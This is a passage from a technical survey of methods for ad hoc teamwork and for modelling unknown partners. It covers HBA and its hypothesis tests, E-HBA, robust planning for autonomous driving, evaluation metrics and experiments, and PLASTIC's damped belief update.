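*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* proposes a check that doesn't require the true types. The designer supplies recorded games and several finished policies for the agent. The algorithm uses the records to estimate how much unwanted behaviour, such as collisions, each policy would cause, and computes a bound that holds at a chosen confidence level. It returns the policy with the highest estimated payoff among those that pass the check, or "No Solution" if none does.

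The list of teammate types only makes these estimates less noisy. A wrong list can leave them noisier, which makes "No Solution" more likely, but they are still correct on average, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee assumes that teammates behave as they did in the records and choose their actions from the current state alone. A partner that learns from the agent's new policy would violate that assumption.

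### Testing a candidate during play

During a game, the agent can check whether the partner's moves look like moves the candidate would have made. A fixed cut-off for the likelihood can't settle this. In one of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's examples, a candidate gives five observed moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Even the most probable sequence had a probability of only 0.05, so the observed sequence's probability of about 0.0005 is weaker evidence against the candidate than it seems.

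Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, which first appeared in 2015, use a statistical test instead. After each of the partner's actions, the agent does the following:

1. It adds the action to a record of the partner's real moves.
2. It gets the candidate's action probabilities for the same situation and draws random actions from them, one for a reference record and one for each of N further artificial records.
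3. It scores every record and subtracts the reference record's score. It then averages this difference over all the rounds so far.
4. It fits a curve to the N artificial differences, which show what to expect if the candidate is correct.
5. It uses the curve to compute a p-value for the real difference and rejects the candidate if this is below 0.01.

The curve is a *skew-normal distribution*, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early in a game. The agent can test a single candidate or its whole belief, since the belief-weighted average of the candidates' predictions is itself a behaviour.

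A p-value is normally the probability that a correct hypothesis would produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. To save computation, the algorithm instead divides the height of the curve at the real difference by its height at the peak. On a symmetric bell curve, this ratio reaches 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, where the ordinary p-value is only about 0.002. Each test therefore rejects candidates less readily than the threshold suggests. But the agent repeats the test every round, so a correct candidate has many chances to fail by bad luck.

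### Three ways to score a record

The first score compares the candidate's probability for each recorded action with its probability for the action it considered most likely:

z₁ = (1/t) Σ_τ π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ) / max_a π_j(H^τ, a, θ).

Suppose the candidate plays A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, but the partner plays each action ten times in 20 rounds. An A scores 1 and a B scores 0.11, so the real record averages 0.56. The artificial records contain about two Bs each and average 0.91. This difference is large enough to show that the candidate is wrong.

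The second score, z₂, is 1 minus the expected gap between the candidate's probability for the recorded action and its probability for an action drawn from the candidate. The third, z₃, measures the overlap between how often each action occurs in the record and the candidate's average probability for it, regardless of the order of play.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine the scores with equal weights because each score can miss some wrong candidates. If the candidate is a fair coin, every possible record scores exactly 1 on z₁ and z₂, even if the partner always plays A. Only z₃ reveals that mismatch, by falling to 0.5. The coin also contradicts their statement that z₁ is, on average, generally highest for the true behaviour. A partner that plays A with probability 0.9 averages 0.91 on z₁ under the correct candidate and 1 under the coin. The test still works because it compares different records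 under one candidate rather than comparing candidates.

The test averages over all the rounds so far. The partner's first move contributes to every term of the average and its latest move only to the last one, so the test reacts slowly if the partner changes its behaviour late in the game.

### Accuracy, and why wrong candidates can pass

In the first experiments, the players ignored each other, and each followed a sequence of random probability distributions over its actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 games of 10,000 steps, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, and repeated this for 2, 10 and 20 actions. They measured accuracy as the share of steps at which the test was correct.

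Most combinations of scores came close to 100 per cent accuracy. The main exception was z₃ alone, which rarely rejected a wrong hypothesis. Over a long game, every sequence of random distributions averages out to equal use of all actions, so z₃ can't distinguish between them. Combining z₂ with z₃ worked but needed more evidence as the number of actions grew. Fifty artificial records were enough, and ten still gave an average accuracy of 90 per cent. One round of the test took less than ten milliseconds.

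These figures don't measure how quickly the test rejects a wrong hypothesis. A test that took 300 steps to do so would still score 97 per cent over 10,000 steps, but most foraging games would be over by step 300.

The second set of experiments used players that react to each other, drawn from the three generators described earlier: leader-follower-trigger agents, decision trees and neural networks. The test was generally good at accepting correct hypotheses about these players, but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. Every combination of scores gave the same result, so the scores were not the cause.

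The agent sees only the reactions it provokes. A decision tree reacts to the other player's last three moves, so an agent that always plays the same action soon sees the tree's response to only one of the eight possible sequences. If the candidate differs from the partner only in its responses to the other seven, the agent can't detect the difference from the moves it observes.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then made the observing player choose at random, which tests more of the partner's responses. Accuracy improved a good deal, especially for the trees, but remained fairly low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. Random play also lowers the player's payoff when the partner punishes. Passing the test therefore shows only that a candidate is consistent with the partner's behaviour in the situations that have come up.

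### Adding a learned model or playing safe

Rejecting a candidate shows that it is wrong but doesn't provide a replacement. One remedy is to add a learning model to the list, such as a conceptual type, which predicts from the partner's own past moves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that if the model is sure to learn the true behaviour, the list eventually stops being critical. In the L, R, L, R game, even a model that only counts moves is enough. It soon holds most of the belief, because the wrong candidate gives each move the partner makes a probability of 1 per cent. Whenever the counts are equal, the agent chooses at random and has an even chance of matching its partner.

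The agent can also fall back on a *maximin* strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff and requires no candidates. This means taking the small item on the foraging grid, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors. The loss can be large if the partner was willing to cooperate. Albrecht and colleagues suggest the fallback for an agent that persistently rejects its hypotheses, and they advise combining p-values with other evidence. That caution makes sense because a single false rejection could end a profitable partnership.

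### Combining types with expert algorithms

An *expert algorithm* chooses among a list of strategies for its own side, called experts, by the payoffs each has earned so far. It needs no model of the other player, but past payoffs can be a poor guide when the other player adapts. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. If the algorithm tries each expert for only a few rounds, "always cooperate" earns 0 a round and "always defect" earns 1. The algorithm therefore favours defection and misses the 3 a round that cooperation would earn from the fifth round on.

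Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *E-HBA*, which first appeared in 2015, add HBA's predictions to such an algorithm. For each expert φ, their method replaces the past average payoff Ū with a mixture:

(1 − C) · Ū(φ) + C · U*(φ).

U*(φ) is the average payoff that HBA's types and belief predict for the next h rounds if the agent follows φ. C is the agent's confidence in its types, a number between 0 and 1. It is the ratio in z₁, averaged over the types according to the belief and over all rounds. When the opponent keeps making moves that are improbable under the types, C falls and the agent goes back to relying on experience.

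If the types correctly describe the opponent above, the predicted payoffs for cooperating over a seven-round look-ahead are four 0s and three 3s, an average of 1.29. Defecting averages 1. If cooperation has earned nothing so far, its value in the mixture is higher than defection's only when C is above 0.78. With a look-ahead of six rounds or fewer, its value is never higher, whatever C is.

Albrecht and colleagues applied E-HBA to five expert algorithms in the 78 two-player games from their study of priors. Each game ran ten times for 5,000 rounds, with five experts, five types and a horizon of five rounds. The opponent was either a randomly generated type or a fictitious player.

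E-HBA improved the expert algorithms in every setting when the true type was on the list. The largest gains were 10 per cent for UCB1 and 15 per cent for EEE, an algorithm designed for opponents that react. Computing time rose about tenfold. Plain HBA earned more than any of these algorithms because it can choose the best action in each round and isn't limited to five fixed strategies.

When the true type was missing, plain HBA often ended up playing at random. E-HBA earned substantially more and performed about as well as the original expert algorithm. Sometimes it did better, when one of the types happened to resemble the opponent. The exceptions were Hedge and Exp3, which in some cases did significantly worse with E-HBA. They use total payoffs instead of averages, and a total over thousands of rounds doesn't combine well with a prediction for five rounds.

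The comparison probably makes HBA look more fragile than it has to be, because HBA plays at random when every candidate has a probability of zero, and a small slip probability would prevent this. The confidence measure C also has the same weakness as z₁, as Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge. If the types predict every action with equal probability, C goes to 1 whatever the opponent does. E-HBA is still a sensible safeguard in a long repeated game, where the agent has time to try several experts and learn what payoffs they get.

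### Planning for the worst case within a range

A car at a junction has no time for that. Other drivers' behaviour also varies along a continuum, for example in how much room they leave when they give way, so a short list of exact behaviours will always miss some. Records of ordinary traffic rarely include extremes such as emergency braking. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) covers a whole range of behaviour instead of a list of exact ones.

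The designer picks a physical quantity, such as the gap that another driver wants to keep, and sets its limits from what is physically possible. The method divides this range into K equal parts and treats each part as one hypothesis. It keeps a belief over the parts, using the sum posterior, but plans for the worst action within each part:

E(a_i) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H^t) · min_{a_{−i} ∈ A(θ)} Q(a_i, a_{−i}).

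Here θ assigns one part of the range to each other driver, and A(θ) contains the actions those drivers might then take. If the car is 90 per cent sure that another driver will leave a gap of five to ten metres, it gives that part of the range a weight of 0.9 and plans for the gap within it that would be worst for the car.

K determines how cautious the car is. With K = 1, the car plans for the worst behaviour in the whole range. As K grows, the parts become narrower and the method comes closer to ordinary HBA. Planning for the worst case also reduces the search, because the planner can focus on one bad action per driver instead of averaging over many combinations. The planner looks for each driver's worst action separately, which only approximates the worst combination.

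Bernhard and Knoll first tested this on nine agents whose paths cross at a single point. Two agents collide if they pass that point in the same step. At every step, each of the eight uncontrolled agents drew the gap it aimed to keep from the controlled one from its own hidden range. Each planner had 200 trials of up to 50 steps.

- **Pure worst-case planning** (K = 1) was so cautious that it usually ran out of time.
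- **The ordinary planner**, which used the same parts but averaged over the actions within each, caused a small number of collisions.
- **The robust planner** had no collisions. With at least eight parts, it reached its goal significantly more often than the ordinary planner.

With K = 16, when the other agents were equally likely to want to pass first or second, the robust planner reached its goal as often as an averaging planner that knew the others' true behaviour. Results got worse with more parts, and Bernhard and Knoll suggest that the belief becomes unstable when it covers too many hypotheses.

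The second test was a lane change in dense simulated traffic, again with 200 trials per planner. The other drivers varied in five properties, including desired speed and following distance, but the planner's hypotheses covered only one or two of these. The robust planner was only slightly better than the ordinary one, and both came close to a planner that knew the true behaviour. With 50 search iterations, only the robust planner still avoided collisions. Hypotheses about desired speed alone gave the best success rate. Covering both speed and following distance took 256 hypotheses and brought no improvement.

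In both tests, the simulated drivers followed the same formula as the planner's hypotheses, but different or additional parameters varied. The results support the method for drivers with unknown parameters, but don't show how well it would work for a driver who follows a different formula, such as one who hasn't seen the car.

The designer also can't tell from a robust plan how much risk the car is taking. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2021) limits this risk explicitly. It defines a safety envelope, such as a minimum distance to other cars, and caps the expected share of driving time during which the car violates it. Suppose a plan has four possible futures with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, in which the car would violate the envelope for two thirds, none, one third and half of the time, respectively. The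 expected share is then 0.35, so the plan is acceptable only if the cap is at least that high. Collisions have a separate cap close to zero.

A cap above zero lets the car keep moving in dense traffic, where a strict envelope could stop it completely. Human drivers also violate safe distances some of the time, and more often during rush hour. During its search, the planner raises the penalty for violations when their predicted share is above the cap and lowers it when the share is below. In simulation, the share of time spent in violation matched the specified level. The planner predicts that share from its belief over the same kind of hypotheses, so a driver whose behaviour falls outside the range they cover could still push the real share above the cap.

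## Measuring performance, and what the experiments found

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measure flexibility and efficiency, which apply to tasks in general. More specific measures, such as the share of driving time spent too close to other cars, are useful for a car but not for a forager or a trading agent.

### Flexibility and efficiency

Both measures are averages over whole games. A *path* ρ is the full record of a game: every state, every type that chance drew and every joint action. Its probability under a type distribution Δ, written Pr(ρ | Δ), is the product over all steps of the probabilities of the types, the players' actions and the next state. Let Φ be the set of paths on which the players complete the task, and let D be the set of type distributions on which the designer wants to test the agent. *Flexibility* is

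F = (1/|D|) Σ_{Δ∈D} Σ_{ρ∈Φ} Pr(ρ | Δ),

the probability of completing the task, averaged over the type distributions. *Efficiency* is

E = (1/|D|) Σ_{Δ∈D} Σ_{ρ∈Φ} Pr(ρ | Δ, Φ) · U(ρ)^{r₁} / t_ρ^{r₂},

where U(ρ) is the agent's total payoff on the path, t_ρ is the number of steps, and Pr(ρ | Δ, Φ) is the probability of the path given that the players complete the task. The exponents r₁ and r₂ are at least 1 and set the relative importance of payoff and time. In the foraging experiments both were 1, which makes E the average payoff per step in completed games. An even value of r₁ would cause trouble there. A player whose partners load everything ends the game with a small negative total, and squaring it would turn the loss into a gain.

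Exact values require a sum over every possible game, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate both measures from K sample games:

1. Draw a type distribution at random from D.
2. Play one game under that distribution, with the ad hoc agent controlling its player.
3. If the players complete the task, add 1 to the flexibility total and add the game's payoff per step to the efficiency total.
4. After K games, divide both totals by K.

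Some games would never end, so the designer also needs a cut-off. In the foraging tests it was 1,000 steps.

The last step does not match the definition of efficiency, because dividing by all K games counts every unfinished game as a zero. Suppose two robots each play 100 games, half with partner X and half with partner Y:

| | Patient robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Games completed with X | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
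| Games completed with Y | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Payoff per step in completed games with X | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Payoff per step in completed games with Y | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flexibility | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Efficiency by the definition | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency by the sampling procedure | 0.095 | 0.085 |

The patient robot is more flexible under both the definition and the sampling procedure. The hasty robot is more efficient under the definition, but the patient one is more efficient under the sampling procedure. Estimating efficiency as defined requires averaging over the completed games with each partner, then averaging those results across partners. If an agent never completes the task with some partner, its efficiency is undefined.

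Efficiency can also mislead on its own, because the hasty robot's 55 failures don't lower it. A care home would probably choose the patient robot, but a trading firm that loses little when a deal falls through might prefer the hasty one. In a match with a fixed number of rounds, efficiency is the average payoff per round.

### The rival algorithms

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared HBA with three learning algorithms:

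- **JAL** (joint action learning), which Claus and Boutilier described in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, counts how often the other players take each action and best-responds to those frequencies.
- **CJAL** (conditional joint action learning), from Banerjee and Sen's *Reaching Pareto Optimality in Prisoner's Dilemma Using Conditional Joint Action Learning* (2005), keeps separate counts for each of its own actions, as if the other player could react to its move within the same round.
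- **WoLF-PHC**, which Bowling and Veloso introduced in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001), shifts its own strategy towards actions that have paid well, quickly while it is losing and slowly while it is winning.

None of the three rival algorithms stood out at the time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, tested these three and two more in small repeated games against other learners. In two-player games where the players had different favourite outcomes, the five algorithms' average payoffs ranged only from 3.01 to 3.04 on a scale of 1 to 4. The three rivals were therefore a reasonable sample of the general-purpose learners of 2012. But their designers developed them for groups of identical agents, and none starts with a list of candidate behaviours. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did not include Barrett and colleagues'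 type-based planner, which would have been a closer match for HBA.

### The main foraging experiment

The largest foraging test used a 10×10 grid with three players and eight items. Every agent played the same 1,000 games, with random starting positions and random levels from 1 to 3. Items never lay on the border or directly next to each other, so players could always get around them.

Each of the other two players was either one of the four hand-written foragers, with a sight range of five, seven or nine squares, or a learner that used JAL or CJAL. Each had a 20 per cent chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's list of types had only the four hand-written foragers with unlimited sight, so it contained none of the true types.

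All the algorithms used the same planning framework and simulated ten paths of up to 30 steps after each real step. As a human benchmark, six people who did not know the technical details each played all 1,000 games over seven days.

| Player | Flexibility | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | Best human above every version of HBA |
| HBA, time-weighted sum posterior | about 0.83 | Over 200% above the rivals |
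| HBA, product posterior | about 0.83 | Over 100% above the rivals |
| CJAL | 0.749 | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 0.744 | – |
| JAL | 0.734 | – |

Each algorithm played 1,000 games, so HBA's eight-point lead over CJAL in flexibility is more than four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead in efficiency is also too large to come from the flaw in the sampling procedure. If the published figures count unfinished games as zeros, HBA's higher completion rate would inflate its advantage over JAL by about 13 per cent, far less than a doubling.

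The way the rivals learn explains the result better. JAL keeps separate counts for every state. With all eight items in place, three players can stand on the remaining squares in about 750,000 ways, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so JAL rarely has useful counts for the state it is in. HBA's candidates predict an action in any state, even one that no player has visited. The experiment supports using candidates that generalise across states, but a rival that grouped similar states together would have been harder to beat.

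The types on HBA's list also resembled the true types, although none matched exactly. Four of the six partner classes were on the list except for their sight range, and a range of nine squares covers all or nearly all of a 10×10 grid. The two learning classes added little variety because they had come to act much like two of the foragers on the list. The same people wrote the partners and the list, so the test provides little evidence about how HBA would perform with a partner whose behaviour nobody foresaw.

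The humans completed every game, so the 17 per cent that HBA left unfinished could be completed. The best human was also more efficient than a version of HBA that always knew the other players' current types, so better beliefs alone would not have closed the gap between HBA and the best human. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute part of this gap to people's greater ability to plan, which seems right because HBA looks at only ten sampled futures per step.

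### Matches against exhibition visitors

Unlike simulated partners, people may not behave as programmers expect. At the Royal Society Summer Science Exhibition in London in 2012, 427 visitors aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17, played against HBA. Each visitor chose the Prisoner's Dilemma (186 people) or rock-paper-scissors (241) and played two matches of 20 rounds in random order. One match was against HBA and the other was against a rival, CJAL in the Prisoner's Dilemma or JAL in rock-paper-scissors. The visitors did not know which opponent was which.

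HBA used the hand-written candidates described earlier, five for the Prisoner's Dilemma and six for rock-paper-scissors. The six covered four kinds of player, two of which had separate versions for looking back one round and two rounds. HBA gave the candidates equal prior probabilities and used the time-weighted sum posterior to allow for switches between them.

HBA's average payoff did not differ significantly from its rival's in either game. What differed was how the matches went.

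In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds in more than 50 of the 186 matches (over 28 per cent). This never happened with CJAL. The two players' combined payoff was also significantly higher with HBA. Since HBA earned about the same as CJAL, most of that gain must have gone to the visitors. This is a good result for anyone who wants machines that people benefit from playing with, but HBA was designed to maximise its own payoff, which was not measurably higher than CJAL's.

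Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this result to HBA's planning. HBA uses its candidates to predict how a person will react to moves it has not yet tried, so it can cooperate now to bring about cooperation later. The choice of candidates probably helped too, since none of the five defects unconditionally. The planning formula used at the exhibition also favours cooperation more than HBA's definition does.

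CJAL, for its part, had very little time. Banerjee and Sen had shown that two CJAL learners can come to cooperate with these same payoffs, but only after about 1,000 rounds. Their learners choose at random for the first 400 rounds, so each of the four joint actions occurs about 100 times. Defecting has then earned an average of 3 and cooperating 1.5, and both learners defect. Every further round of mutual defection pays 1 and pulls the average for defecting down. After n such rounds it is

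(600 + n) / (200 + n),

which drops below 1.5 when n passes 600. Both learners then switch to cooperation and stay with it. If they keep choosing at random in 10 per cent of rounds, they settle on defection instead.

A shorter random phase would shorten the wait in proportion. The exhibition version also planned up to ten rounds ahead and kept separate counts for each possible outcome of the previous round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that these counts improved its play, but keeping them meant that 20 rounds of evidence had to cover eight combinations of previous outcome and current action. The result is fair evidence that a list of candidates helps in short matches, but it doesn't establish which method would do better in long ones.

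In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won 53.71 per cent of its matches and JAL won 43.98 per cent, yet their average payoffs were statistically equal. This is possible because a match won by one round adds as much to the win rate as a match won by ten. For example, an agent that wins six matches by two points each and loses four by three breaks even, and so does an agent that wins four by three and loses six by two, but the first has won 60 per cent of its matches and the second 40 per cent.

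Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found the difference in winning rates significant at the 5 per cent level, but if one treats the matches as independent, the gap is only about twice its standard error. HBA also plans for points rather than matches won, so the winning rate does not measure its objective.

Their explanation for the higher winning rate is that HBA noticed changes in the visitors' behaviour faster than JAL did. They report these averages per match:

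| Game | Types per visitor | Rounds per type |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4.45 | 4.96 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 8.25 | 2.46 |

These figures count how often HBA's most probable candidate changed, so they reflect HBA's beliefs as much as people's behaviour. Because the time weighting kept only the last six moves, someone who chose moves at random would fit first one candidate and then another by chance, and each change would count as a switch of type. Having the same visitors play a version of HBA with the product posterior would have tested the explanation more directly, but the exhibition did not include one.

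Albrecht acknowledges that the experiment did not always follow the protocols of behavioural economics, for example on sampling and control groups. Visitors to a science exhibition are also younger than most of the people a care robot would meet. But each person played both opponents without knowing which was which, so many differences between people do not affect the comparison. The main limit is that the games were small. With only two or three actions, a handful of short programmes was enough, and a designer cannot infer from either game how many candidates a household task would need.

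### Level-based foraging as a benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the foraging game to test many kinds of multiagent learning besides HBA, often with rules that change what a good score means. In the 2012 version, every player that helps load an item receives the item's full level as its payoff. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the payoff among the loaders in proportion to their levels, and two players compete for five items on a 9×9 grid. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a team reward to groups of 5, 10 or 15 players, who see only three squares around them on a 20×20 grid.

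A success rate from one version of a game is a poor guide to another, because small changes can decide whether an agent learns anything. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an 8×8 grid with three players and two items that players could load only by acting together. A standard learner succeeded in 0.1 per cent of games within 100,000 training games, because it almost never loaded an item jointly by chance. With extra rewards to guide its learning, it succeeded in more than 94 per cent.

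Some versions still test how an agent acts with an unfamiliar partner. *PADiff* (2025) pairs its agent with teammates it has not seen before in foraging, a pursuit game and Overcooked. *NestRL* (2026) is close to the running example of the robot and its partner. Two players start on opposite halves of an 8×8 grid with three items, each of a different kind, and must load one of them together. The game ends when they load an item or after 80 steps. A player can tell which item its partner wants only from the partner's movements, so a player that works this out sooner has more time to reach the item.

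Measures have also become more detailed. *Coordination Matters* (2026) records when players with enough combined level first stand next to an item and how many of their attempts to load it succeed. These measures distinguish a team that arrives late from one that arrives on time but fails to load together, which flexibility and efficiency would not.

Another weakness of raw scores is that a low one may be the partner's fault. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, therefore divides the team's score by the score that a best response to the same partner would achieve. For example, 0.20 with a partner who allows at most 0.25 counts as 80 per cent, while 0.30 with a partner who allows 0.50 counts as 60 per cent. The best response is usually estimated by training an agent with that one partner. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat it, so the library's developers raised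 their estimates to the best score seen. Human players also beat the HBA agent that knew the correct types, so its score was not an upper limit either.

The *JaxAHT* library includes foraging on 7×7 and 12×12 grids, with a shared team reward and partners that are hand-written, trained or derived from human play. The human data come from 1,299 games by 180 people. Its comparison of learning algorithms included two, LIAM and MeLIBA, that build an explicit summary of the partner's behaviour. On both foraging grids they did about as well as PPO, a standard learning algorithm that builds no such summary. In Overcooked, where one cook may have to fetch onions while the other delivers dishes, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO. The developers attribute this to the task's distinct roles, which make the best response depend more on the partner. They also suggest that a learner with memory can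 pick up a partner's habits without a separate model. The comparison did not include HBA, and neither LIAM nor MeLIBA uses a list of types, but the results suggest that a good score on these foraging grids is weak evidence that an agent models its partner well.

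## Choosing between HBA and other methods for unknown partners and opponents

HBA needs a designer who can write down plausible behaviours before the game starts. Other methods learn about the partner from its moves in the current game, from records of earlier teammates or from long training. The source of this knowledge affects how soon the agent can act sensibly and how it copes with an unfamiliar kind of partner.

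### Counting actions

The simplest model of another player is a count of its past actions, as in *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. If the partner has played A in seven of ten rounds, the agent expects A with probability 0.7 and plays a best response to that prediction.

A tally of the partner's actions requires no candidate types, but it needs more observations. To estimate a probability near one half to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, the agent needs about 96 observations. In the earlier example, HBA needed only 12 or 13 rounds to identify the type that plays A with probability 0.9, because it had only two types to choose between. If the partner really plays A 70 per cent of the time, the tally's estimate will approach 0.7 as observations accumulate, while HBA can only choose between two wrong types.

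A plain tally also can't represent how a partner reacts to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent thinks its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p, whatever the agent does. Defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, and cooperating is worth 3p. Defecting is better for every p, so a fictitious player never cooperates on purpose, even when its partner plays tit-for-tat.

The usual remedy is to keep separate counts for different situations, as JAL does for states and CJAL does for the agent's own actions. But the number of situations grows quickly with the length of the history considered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one round of history gives four situations and three rounds give 64. To observe each of the 64 situations 96 times, the agent would need more than 6,000 rounds, even if they all came up equally often. The agent also has no counts for situations it hasn't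 encountered.

As Albrecht and colleagues point out, a type predicts what an agent will do even in situations that haven't come up yet, though these predictions may be wrong if the type is wrong. Counting the partner's past actions in each situation is the better choice in a long game with few situations and a partner whose habits are stable but hard to guess.

### Playbooks and plan recognition

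It can be easier to describe what a team does than what each member does. *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* (2004) introduced the *playbook* for CMDragons, a team of soccer robots. Each play is a plan for the whole team, and the team adapts its choice of play to the opponent. Those robots had a common designer, but Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied teams whose members don't know each other, and used playbooks to control one of the members.

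A play resembles a type, but it also specifies when it applies, when it ends, and what role each player has. On the foraging grid, a play for the large item might apply whenever two players' combined level is high enough to load it. It would send one player to the west side of the item and the other to the east side, and end when they load the item or one of them walks away. The robot can use the play both to predict what its partner will do and to decide where to stand. A joiner type only predicts the partner's actions, so HBA has to plan the robot's own actions.

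However, such a play assumes that the partner will go along with it. Unless the designer adds probabilities, the robot also can't weigh the chance that its partner will come to the large item against the certain payoff from the small one.

*Plan recognition* infers a person's goal by matching observed actions to a library of plans. A plan can specify the order of its steps and which steps make others possible. If a care home resident fills the kettle and takes out a cup, a robot can infer that the resident is making tea and fetch the milk. This works well for people who pursue a goal in recognisable steps, but a list of steps doesn't predict what the resident will do if the robot picks up the kettle first. An HBA type can predict this because it takes the robot's own actions into account.

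*Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) combines hand-written rules with small learned models. In simulated soccer, one rule prevents the agent from shooting when it is far from the goal. In a fort-defense game, another rule has the agent assume that attackers spread out, but the agent can drop this assumption if observations contradict it.

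The agent predicts the other players' actions using small decision trees learned from about 10,000 examples, whereas other systems use hundreds of thousands or millions. It can select, revise or replace these trees during play. It matched or outperformed methods that rely on large datasets, particularly when training data was limited or the team's membership changed. However, someone has to write the rules for each new domain.

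### Ad hoc teamwork

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) argued that robots and programs would increasingly have to work with unfamiliar teammates, so nobody could develop a team strategy in advance.

Researchers who study ad hoc teamwork usually assume a shared payoff, so the agent doesn't need to guard against exploitation by its teammates. But the teammates may still play badly, so fitting in with them isn't necessarily the best way to help.

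Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, use the evaluation procedure that Stone and his co-authors proposed:

1. Draw a task at random, and a team whose expected score on it is above a chosen minimum.
2. Remove one member at random and put the ad hoc agent in its place.
3. Record the team's score.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores.

The removed member provides a baseline, since the designer can compare the team's score with and without the newcomer. Flexibility and efficiency have no such baseline. The minimum score excludes teams that would fail whoever joined them, which makes comparisons less noisy, but setting it too high also excludes the teams that most need help.

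Barrett and colleagues describe each problem by how well the agent knows its environment, how strongly its teammates react to it and how well it can predict them. They measure the last of these by comparing the teammates' true action probabilities T with the agent's prediction and with a uniform guess U:

K = 1 − JS(T, prediction) / JS(T, U).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. A separate formula gives negative scores to predictions worse than a uniform guess.

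### PLASTIC and its damped belief update

Barrett and colleagues' method, PLASTIC, has two forms, both of which reuse what an agent has learned from past teammates. *PLASTIC–Model* learns a model of each past teammate's behaviour, keeps a belief over these models and plans against them with tree search, much as HBA does. *PLASTIC–Policy* learns a complete policy for playing with each past team and follows the one for the team that currently seems most probable.

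Both expect the new teammates to resemble past ones without matching any exactly. To keep one surprising action from eliminating a good model, PLASTIC uses a gentler rule than Bayes', the *polynomial weights* update:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · [1 − η · (1 − P(a | θ))],

where b(θ) is the belief in model θ, P(a | θ) is the probability the model gave to the observed action, and η is at most 0.5. Even an action that a model considered impossible can't multiply its weight by less than 1 − η.

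Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its partner is a joiner, and the partner takes a step away from the large item. A joiner would do this with probability 0.1 and a loner with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by 0.1 and 0.9. PLASTIC with η = 0.5 multiplies them by 0.55 and 0.95, so the belief in a joiner becomes 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.095), or 0.84. The table also shows the result when the joiner programme has no slip probability and so gives the step probability 0.

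| Update | Belief in a joiner after the step away | The same, if the joiner programme ruled the step out | Average rounds from even odds to 99 to 1, if the partner is a joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| PLASTIC, η = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 |
| PLASTIC, η = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 68 |

The damped update barely reacts to one surprise, but it also takes much longer to learn from ordinary evidence.

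A less obvious weakness of PLASTIC is that it shares the sum posterior's preference for confident candidates. When η is small, PLASTIC's belief after many actions is roughly proportional to the prior times exp(η · Σ P(a | θ)), and the sum in the exponent is the score that the sum posterior uses. The exponential does let the belief approach certainty, which the sum posterior often can't do.

For example, suppose a partner plays A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise. One model describes this correctly, and the other always predicts A. The quantity 1 − P(a | θ) averages 0.42 for the correct model and 0.30 for the wrong one. With η = 0.5, the odds shift steadily towards the wrong model, reaching 99 to 1 after about 130 rounds. Bayes' rule would eliminate the wrong model the first time the partner played B.

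Barrett and colleagues state that the update is guaranteed to converge to the true model if that model is on the list. The example shows that convergence can fail when teammates randomise. If the true model is deterministic, its loss is always zero, so the problem doesn't arise.

Adding a slip probability to every candidate also prevents sudden elimination and lets Bayes' rule find the 70 per cent model. This approach seems preferable if the designer trusts the candidates' probabilities. The damped update makes more sense for models learned from limited data, which may give a rare action a probability of zero only because it never appeared in the data. Barrett and colleagues report that the damped update did better than Bayes' rule in informal tests.

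### How PLASTIC performed

The tests of PLASTIC–Model used the pursuit game, with four predators and a prey that moved at random. The score was the number of captures in 500 steps. The teammates included agents from 29 teams that computer science students had written for a course, without considering that an unfamiliar agent might join.

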